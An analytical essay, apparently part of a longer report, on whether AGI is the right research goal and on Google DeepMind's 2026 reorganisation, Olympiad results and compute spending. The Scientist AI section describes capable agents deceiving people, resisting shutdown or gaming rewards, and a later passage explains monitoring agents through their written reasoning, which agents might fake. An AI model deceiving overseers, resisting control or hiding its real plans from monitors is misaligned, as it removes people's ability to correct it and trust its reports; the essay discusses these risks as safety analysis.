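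Google DeepMind and the researchers who left disagree partly about method and partly about how to divide effort among methods. Genie 3 predicts pixels, which LeCun considers a mistake, and SIMA 2 has a language model at its centre. But Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AGI will need world models, and with Silver that it will probably need continual learning. Unlike them, he wants to add these to language models, which still take up much of his laboratory's effort. Google has also invested in Ineffable, so it could profit from Silver's approach even if Google DeepMind never adopts it.

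## The proposal to give up general intelligence as the goal

LeCun and Silver left to try other methods, but both still want machines with very broad abilities. Other critics want laboratories to change the goal itself. Some think AGI is too vague to guide research, or that specialised systems would work better. Others fear that the laboratories will succeed, and want them to build something safer than a general agent.

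### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against vagueness. The 16 researchers come from universities, companies and non-profit groups, and two work at Google. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
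|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News reports repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers call it "imagination" when a model links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical judgements | Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" does not examine which abilities are worth having |
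| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores, which bring prestige but are a poor guide to real use |
| Generality debt | Builders rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Engineers cannot test a "universal" system under standard operating conditions |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and outside experts have no say in the goal | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits |

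Generality debt is mainly a problem for individual laboratories. If the directors put off deciding which tasks a model is for, their engineers can't choose suitable tests, and the decision gets harder once customers depend on the model. A laboratory can also avoid much bad science by writing down in advance which results would count against its claims. It can refuse to chase benchmark scores too, although investors may punish it for that.

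Exclusion and the illusion of consensus are mostly problems for the field as a whole. A company can define AGI for its own staff, but it can't make journalists, ministers and competitors use the same definition. Nor can it do much about universities' lack of computing power, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count as a kind of exclusion. Hidden value judgements matter for both individual companies and the field, because OpenAI chose to define AGI by economic value and anyone who uses its definition also adopts that choice.

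Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. They would also like computing power to be spread more evenly among goals. This is advice for a field, and a single laboratory can't simply adopt it. A field can be diverse even if each laboratory concentrates on one goal, as long as the goals differ. In 2010, a pluralist would have had good reason to welcome DeepMind because its goal was so unusual.

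They also consider the view that AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. A group at Google DeepMind that included Legg had proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work may avoid some of the traps, but they reply that people want AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think that "intelligence" and "generality" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overall goal, they would make it supporting and benefiting human beings.

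That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since a director couldn't use it to decide whether to build a chatbot or a protein model. A broad mission also need not crowd out specific targets. DeepMind built AlphaFold for a precise task with an outside test while AGI remained its mission. The argument is a good reason for laboratories to set specific goals for each project, but it does not show that a laboratory with such goals would do better by dropping AGI.

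### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) objects to the word "general" itself. It argues that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. Walking feels easier than chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

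They argue that a definition of the field's goal should be feasible, consistent and assessable, and that the best-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment a computer could simulate, which no finite system could master. They call Hassabis's definition inconsistent because it treats the human range of abilities as general. They also call the definition in OpenAI's Charter inconsistent, because it covers only paid work, and say nobody could assess it without an ever-growing list of tasks.

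The charge of inconsistency is mainly about wording, so a laboratory could answer it by renaming its goal "human-range intelligence" and changing nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, because a human standard encourages researchers to imitate people and neglect useful tasks that people can't do.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. LeCun expressed a similar idea later in 2026, citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*).

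This goal is ambitious, because the system has to be able to surpass people at everything, while Hassabis's AGI only has to match them. It is easier in one respect, because the system can learn each skill when someone needs it instead of having them all at once. But it must then learn quickly after release, which today's models largely can't do.

The proposed measure also has the problem that Goldfeder and colleagues find in OpenAI's Charter. Suppose one system learns nine of ten new tasks in an hour each and never learns the tenth, while another learns all ten in a day each. Which system adapts faster depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses and how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to useful ones but do not define "useful".

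Goldfeder and colleagues think their goal favours world models, such as LeCun's JEPA, and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data without human labels. Language models also learn this way during pretraining, and GPT-3 could pick up new text tasks quickly. A laboratory could therefore adopt the new goal and keep its language models. They do not insist on one architecture and argue that the field would progress faster if it explored a wider range of them.

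### Hassabis's reply

The argument had begun in public in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

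Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are general in this sense, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports their reply. Thirty on-off switches can be set in about a billion combinations. Most of the possible rules for giving a yes or no answer to each combination have no description much shorter than a list of all billion answers, which nobody could learn.

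But nobody would want to learn it either. Hassabis also pointed out that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and this breadth is what most people mean by general intelligence.

His appeal to Turing machines is less helpful. Given unlimited time, a program that tried every possible rule until one fitted the data could also learn anything computable, but it would be useless in practice. A laboratory needs to know how many useful tasks a system can learn with the data and chips that will be available, and it cannot work that out from Turing machines or from the vast number of unlearnable rules.

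### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a proof by Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a truly general system is not feasible, and that a specialist should be expected to win on its own task.

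Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples. Suppose a program is given data showing that the first three of four berries are safe to eat, and has to predict whether the fourth is. There are 16 ways to label four berries safe or unsafe. Only two fit the data, one with the fourth berry safe and one with it unsafe. If all 16 labellings are equally likely, either prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and no method can do better.

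The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorem to argue for concentrating on specific domains, and objects that under this assumption the examples a program has seen provide no evidence about any others. A specialised program would therefore do no better than a general one. Even after correctly classifying 10,000 proteins, it would have only an even chance of classifying the next one correctly.

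Real problems are different because they have patterns, many of them simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. At most about one in a million random bit strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real data sets can usually be compressed a great deal.

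Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share this simplicity. They arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the images looked nothing like photographs. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can work in many fields.

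Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. The set must contain every reshuffling of each problem's scores among the possible answers. Searching for the highest point in a mountain range does not meet this condition. Neighbouring points usually have similar heights, so walking uphill is a sensible method, but randomly shuffled heights would no longer form a mountain range. Igel and Toussaint report that practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

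Wolpert and Macready had already accepted that practical problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. They argued that the existence of a pattern does not justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit the pattern. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) adds that engineers often choose the algorithm that did best on held-out data, but that without some assumption about the world, choosing the one that did worst would work equally well.

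The problem of justifying learning from experience is serious, but it applies to specialized and general systems alike. Whenever laboratories train a system of either kind, they assume that future problems will resemble past ones.

In a more practical version of the argument, Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less to use on each task if it must learn more of them. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but if learning algebra also helps with physics, the same computation improves both. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, and point out that unrelated ones can interfere. DeepMind's Gato showed both effects, doing better on some new tasks and worse on Atari.

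A model that can answer questions about both tax law and chemistry is still a general system, even if it sends each input to a specialised part of its network, as many large models do. The drawbacks of generality therefore have to be measured task by task.

### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics allows an unusually direct comparison, because Google DeepMind has tried both specialized and general systems on it. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school students six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, from July 2024, introduced two specialized systems, AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. A year later the company entered an advanced version of Gemini, its general model, in a mode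 called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning at once.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver standard) | 35 (gold standard) |
| Time | No limit; up to three days for some problems | Within the students' 4.5-hour limit |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into a formal language | Ordinary language |

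The score improved only modestly, from near the top of the silver range for the 2024 systems to near the bottom of the gold range for Gemini. *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths* quotes Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, who thought there had been a "big paradigm shift" that the scores did not reflect. The general model needed no translator and no extra time. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* describes Gemini as the first AI system to officially reach the gold standard, and IT-Online reports that the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'.

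The comparison is flawed because the problems were different each year and the general system had another year of research behind it. The system also had some specialist preparation. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, calls the system a "custom research model", and Google DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. But Google DeepMind's result was not a fluke, because an OpenAI language model solved the same five problems and also scored 35.

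The specialists' advantage in Olympiad mathematics therefore lasted about a year at most, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that a specialist should win on its own task. OpenAI's collection of proofs from October 2026 is also evidence against that prediction, since a single model produced it.

Mathematics may suit language models unusually well, however, because people have written down a great deal of it and a computer can check the answers. Proteins are a better case for specialists, because their structures come from laboratory measurements and AlphaFold's design includes facts about geometry that one would not expect to find in a general text model. A general model can also use a specialist as a tool, as language models already do with the proof checker Lean. A laboratory might therefore keep its general models and build specialists for the fields where specialists are still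 better. Google DeepMind nevertheless moved away from separate project teams in 2026.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the few who kept working on neural networks before 2012, wants a different goal for reasons of safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that could match or surpass people at almost everything. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off and it controls more resources. A very capable agent might therefore deceive people or resist their control even if nobody intended it to. Training can produce such behaviour because a system that imitates people may copy their wish to survive, and one that maximises a reward may earn it in unintended ways.

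They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more capable systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent, estimating the risk that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that risk is too high.

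Scientist AI would have general knowledge, so this proposal differs from Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation. The proposal instead gives up autonomy, which OpenAI's Charter includes in its definition of AGI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the training would work. A language model can learn to repeat popular mistakes from its training text. The new system would instead record most texts as claims that somebody made. If a doctor writes that a drug works, the training data would record that the doctor wrote this, and the system would separately estimate whether the drug works. The system would be trained on a fixed set of data and never rewarded for what happened after people acted on its predictions. It would therefore have no incentive to make predictions that change the world in a particular direction.

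The paper also gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P(dangerous) ≤ C × R*

Before training, all possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

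Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to help cause a disaster. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the million-to-one figure is only an illustration, and the safety guarantee depends on how large *C* and *R* are for a real network. If dangerous predictors shared some feature that training favours, *C* could be large. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper sets requirements for relabelling the training data but doesn't give a finished method.

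The main objection to Scientist AI is that customers and governments want agents. A company that sells only predictions may lose to one whose system also books flights, writes software and runs experiments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that competition favours more autonomous systems, and that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

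In April 2026 Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he was now working on a safe agent of this kind. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal. If this works, it would answer much of the objection. But the guarantee published that July applies only to the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it for later work.

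*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related difficulty, that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information, as an agent does. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can identify the most informative experiment and people can then decide whether to run it. This is reasonable for a year-long clinical trial, but much less practical for a programmer who needs hundreds of small tests in an afternoon.

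Scientist AI may also arrive too late. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, received C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin writes that a version that could match the leading models would cost billions. Bengio thinks the large laboratories could afford the experiment but are too busy keeping up with each other to try a different approach.

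### How the nearness of AGI affects each argument

Most reasons for giving up AGI as a goal weaken as it gets closer. A laboratory has less reason to doubt that it can reach AGI after each success, and specialized systems are less attractive once a general model beats them, as happened in Olympiad mathematics. The complaint that the goal is vague hardly depends on how close AGI is.

The argument from danger gets stronger as AGI becomes more likely. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe. If the laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of building AGI, the risk from its work is 0.5 per cent. If new results raise the chance of success to 60 per cent, the risk rises to 6 per cent. The proofs of 2026 therefore strengthened Bengio's case against the laboratories, even though they weakened Marcus's. Someone who agrees with the majority in the AAAI survey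 that current approaches are unlikely to produce AGI has less reason to fear a catastrophe from them.

Bengio told Wiblin that in 2019 he believed AGI was so far off that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it became dangerous. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he treated catastrophic risks as remote until ChatGPT came out. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026) reports that he wants laboratories to stop developing ever more capable systems.

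However, if one laboratory gives up AGI while its competitors continue, the risk may barely fall, and the most cautious developer will have left the field. Bengio therefore also wants an international agreement under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others.

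## Google DeepMind's reorganisation in 2026

The kind of competition that worries Bengio drove Google DeepMind's biggest change of strategy since the 2023 merger. Its leaders thought AGI was within reach. In May 2026 Hassabis said it could arrive within four years, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes the forecast to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. It was much less clear that Google would be the company to build it.

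### How Google lost its lead

Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released the model in early August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google released three smaller models in the meantime, but the strongest ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on Artificial Analysis's index.

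Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from giving coding too low a priority. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

A model's coding ability matters to many people who never write programs, because a model that can write and run code can also sort files, collect figures and draft documents. Anthropic built Cowork, an agent for office work, on the same technology as its coding tool. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding, which by then was using most of the available computing power. Falling behind at coding may also slow research, because AI experiments are programs, and a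 laboratory whose model codes badly gets less help building the next one.

According to the engineers, Google had the right kind of model but had trained it for the wrong tasks. The company could not have anticipated this mistake from any of the usual criticisms of language models.

Senior researchers were leaving at the same time. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. The reasons employees gave Nolan for such exits included large offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. Some people left for reasons unrelated to Google's competitive position, such as Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned over an agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The departures were a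 serious loss, but the variety of reasons makes them weak evidence that the research strategy was wrong.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

Before he left, Jumper had spent part of the year on "Code Strike", a group that Google created to catch up in coding. His move was part of a wider reassignment of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers. Google DeepMind had reassigned most of them over the previous year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which cites a Financial Times report. Some went to Gemini projects and others to work on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left altogether.

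Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's work on science, said that for nine years the laboratory had given every project a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he added. The laboratory was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem and eventually automate some of their work.

Google DeepMind had a good case for breaking up the AlphaFold team in particular. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. A general model had also overtaken Google DeepMind's specialist systems at the Mathematical Olympiad.

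A general policy of giving up dedicated teams like AlphaFold's is harder to justify. The AlphaFold researchers had one problem, a test run by outsiders, and several years in which they were allowed to fail. A group that builds a research assistant for every science has no such test. If the assistant helps with a thousand projects and none of them produces anything like AlphaFold, nobody will know whether a dedicated team would have done so.

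The laboratory still builds specialist systems, however. Moon FM (2026) lists autumn episodes of the laboratory's podcast about WeatherNext 3, which forecasts the weather, and AlphaGenome 2, which interprets DNA.

### The changes of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the new leadership on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. He had joined in 2012 after studying under LeCun, and helped develop DQN. He now runs Gemini development, frontier model research, the Gemini app and the tools for outside developers.

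Hassabis told staff in a message quoted by 9to5Google (2026) that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced him out. They said he had been handing over Gemini for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred scientific puzzles.

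On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, three other long-serving Google researchers and engineers. Vinyals had been another of Gemini's leaders, so the project lost him and Shazeer within about two months. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent.

Discovery Loop aims to automate the whole research cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, analysing the result and using it to choose the next hypothesis. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that the company will begin with large machine learning experiments and later apply the method to other sciences and engineering. Machine learning is a convenient place to start because a computer can run the entire experiment, whereas chemistry also requires a person or machine to mix the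 chemicals.

The founders chose to form a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Dean said being outside a public company left them freer to make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

Alphabet was a founding investor, and Google will supply the company's computing power for its first year, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Alphabet also holds a large stake in Anthropic. As with Google's investment in Ineffable, Alphabet will share the profits if these companies succeed, but its own researchers may not learn how the companies' methods work, and it cannot redirect the people who understand them.

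### Who controls the laboratory

Three engineers told Nolan that the changes moved power from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They pointed out that the laboratory no longer had a chief executive of its own, since Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. One called it a small step in a gradual trend and said many colleagues were upset to lose both Hassabis and some of their separation from Google.

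Google disputed this. Its spokesperson said that the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research freedom.

Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Mountain View in 2025 to be closer to Google's leaders, particularly its co-founder Sergey Brin, who now works with the Gemini researchers every day. CTech reports that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also told staff that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's reporting structure. These facts support the engineers' account of who sets priorities. They don't contradict Google's statement about its London office, because a laboratory can keep its building, and even its choice of methods, while managers elsewhere decide which products come first.

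The shorter chain of command helps a company that is behind, because one person can move chips and engineers to coding without negotiating between two organisations. Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect and helps settle disputes over its specialised chips. But the change may hurt research that won't improve a product for years. DeepMind protected AlphaFold through such a period, but a manager whose main task is the next Gemini has less reason to protect similar projects.

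### One general approach

In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the laboratory had enough researchers to scale up existing methods and look for new breakthroughs at the same time, both "with maximum force". Kavukcuoglu described a more concentrated strategy on Google DeepMind's podcast on 19 November. Summarising The Decoder's report on the podcast, Schock (2026) writes in *Deepmind* that the laboratory was moving from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold or fusion towards one general approach for both science and products.

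Kavukcuoglu said that researchers still build each generation of Gemini individually instead of following a fixed recipe, and that teams work on later generations in parallel. Training relies partly on data that the model generates as it searches for strategies absent from human examples. Unlike Ineffable, DeepMind keeps human data at the centre of training because Kavukcuoglu thinks the models would otherwise become less suited to how people want to work, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026).

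AI agents now carry out some of the research on the next Gemini. They control part of the laboratory's computing power and use it to test hypotheses, train small trial models and evaluate the results. Faisal notes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) that Google has not said how much computing power the agents control or which experiments need a person's approval.

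Researchers monitor the agents by reading the reasoning each agent writes out before it acts. The laboratory deliberately does not reward this reasoning in training, because an agent rewarded for reasoning that looked harmless might learn to write harmless-looking plans and carry out different ones. Even without that incentive, an agent may not write down everything that affects its decision.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times at the end of November that AGI remains the laboratory's "north star", although he said it had no concrete definition. He had already said on the podcast that there would never be a benchmark for it. Instead, he would look at whether people trust everyday AI products to make decisions for them, as they trust a colleague.

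This standard is very different from Hassabis's, and it fits badly with Burnell and colleagues' attempt to measure AGI with tests. Trust captures something that tests miss, because a system that scores well but fails unpredictably is of little use as a colleague. But people may trust a fluent system that does not deserve it, or refuse to give a very capable one access to their bank account. A laboratory that judged its research by trust would have trouble telling whether trust had risen because its models were better or because its marketing was.

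### The recovery

Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. They returned Google to the top of the industry's rankings, alongside Anthropic, according to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, which carries the Financial Times interview in Spanish. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind no longer had any chance of returning to the frontier. Gemini researchers kept the report on their desks as motivation and later demanded a retraction.

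The dates don't support crediting the recovery to the reorganisation, though it came soon afterwards. Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory had identified the necessary investments six or seven months before the interview, which means around April or May. Search Engine Journal quotes him saying that some of the work behind two earlier models, Gemini 3.6 and 3.7, went back a year or more. He denied any sudden change.

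He may deserve some personal credit, since Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to him for about a year, but for the same reason he shares responsibility for the delays.

Kavukcuoglu also told the Financial Times that the strategy had not changed, which seems to contradict Kohli. The two were probably talking about different things. The goal was still AGI and the main method was still a large model, but Google DeepMind had changed how it organised people around them.

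### Two accounts of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that the full version was still some way off. Ten days later, the Financial Times published an interview in which he credited advances in recursive self-improvement for the recent jump in Gemini's abilities and the faster pace of releases.

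The two statements are consistent if the first is about a loop that runs without people and the second about one in which AI does part of the work. Pichai had made this distinction in October. He said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, but that agents and researchers already worked together in loops on various parts of model development.

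AlphaEvolve, an older Google agent based on Gemini, shows why help with one part of a process may speed up the whole only slightly. In 2025 Google announced that the agent had sped up a matrix multiplication program by 23 per cent. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1 per cent, although training uses the program heavily. A program that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so to save 1 per cent overall it must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the training time. Even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

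The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a new model takes 20 weeks, with 12 weeks of experiments that agents can run and 8 weeks of decisions and long training runs that they cannot speed up. Agents that work twice as fast as people cut the total to 14 weeks, and even infinitely fast agents cut it only to 8. The laboratory can get below 8 weeks only if AI takes over more of the remaining stages, which is why the difference between a partial loop and a complete one matters so much.

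Nobody outside Google can tell how much self-improvement contributed to Gemini 4. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* lists other causes that Kavukcuoglu named, including earlier investments and Google's control of its own chips and data centres. Gemini 4 also had the company's largest pretraining run so far, so it would probably have been better than its predecessors even if people had done all the research.

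### What the strategy costs

Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. In July it raised its forecast from $190 billion, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. By then its spending had made its free cash flow negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. In October investors' doubts about the plan cut its market value by half a trillion dollars in a day. This is closer to what Marcus feared in 2019 than anything that happened then, although the investors were objecting to the cost and not to a research method.

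The new money could do little for Gemini 4. Pichai told Big Technology that Google's computing power in 2026 depended on decisions he made in 2024, when AI could do much less. A laboratory that is behind therefore has to work mainly with the chips it already has, moving them and its researchers between projects. Google also gave up some immediate revenue from cloud customers to keep computing power for its own models, although its cloud revenue had just grown by 82 per cent in a year.

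Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis thinks Google could do very well without having the best model, because it also owns chips, a cloud business and products with billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on their models. So Google could have accepted slightly weaker models than theirs and spent less. Kavukcuoglu ruled this out, calling the frontier "priority zero".

### Calls to slow down

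In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow its gains in AI capabilities, and Hassabis supported him. Hassabis has long worried about AI causing a catastrophe by accident. He also no longer ran Google DeepMind, which would have to hold back its models in a slowdown. Kavukcuoglu, who now ran it, was trying to overtake Anthropic.

The leading laboratory loses the most from a slowdown. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and both agree not to go beyond the leader's present level until they have better safeguards. The leader has to stop at once, while the other can carry on for six months and catch up. Google was about that far behind in coding in August. Hassabis's support for a slowdown may still be sincere, but the same proposal would be more convincing from a company that was ahead.

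On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is calculated from the pretraining loss that Pachocki had published earlier that month.

Such a limit could restrain the wrong models. Among OpenAI's older models, a limit set at a loss of 0.90 would have held back GPT-4.5 until the company had shown adequate safeguards, but not the more capable o3. Kaplan objected on 4 December that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

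## How a laboratory should divide its effort under doubt

Even if the laboratories agree on such a limit, each will still have to decide how much to spend on each method. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before AI laboratories had budgets in the billions of dollars. Their models show what a director would have to believe for persisting, diversifying or switching to make sense, though they don't give one right answer.

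### Testing several designs at once

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends running competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

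Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from a 1961 article by Nelson. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the aircraft costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design to 64 per cent, so the averages fall to $88 million and 51 months.

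Scherer points out that the Air Force could save more money by testing one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes, this costs about $80 million on average but takes 66 months, so the main reason to test in parallel is to finish sooner.

The atomic bomb programme hedged heavily. In 1942 the US government backed five ways of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four of them into production. The experts' ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was one of the favourites in December 1941, but its production plant was cancelled within a year.

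In Scherer's calculations, the best number of parallel attempts rises with the value of success and falls as each attempt becomes more likely to succeed. People who think that AGI would be enormously valuable, and that any one method will probably fail, therefore have good reason to want many methods tried. But Nelson's advice also assumes that a cheap prototype shows which design is good. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas let a laboratory predict a large language model's loss from the losses of smaller models, but nobody has an equivalent for an untried method. For example, a funder who judged neural networks by their 1990s prototypes would have dropped them.

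### A worked example

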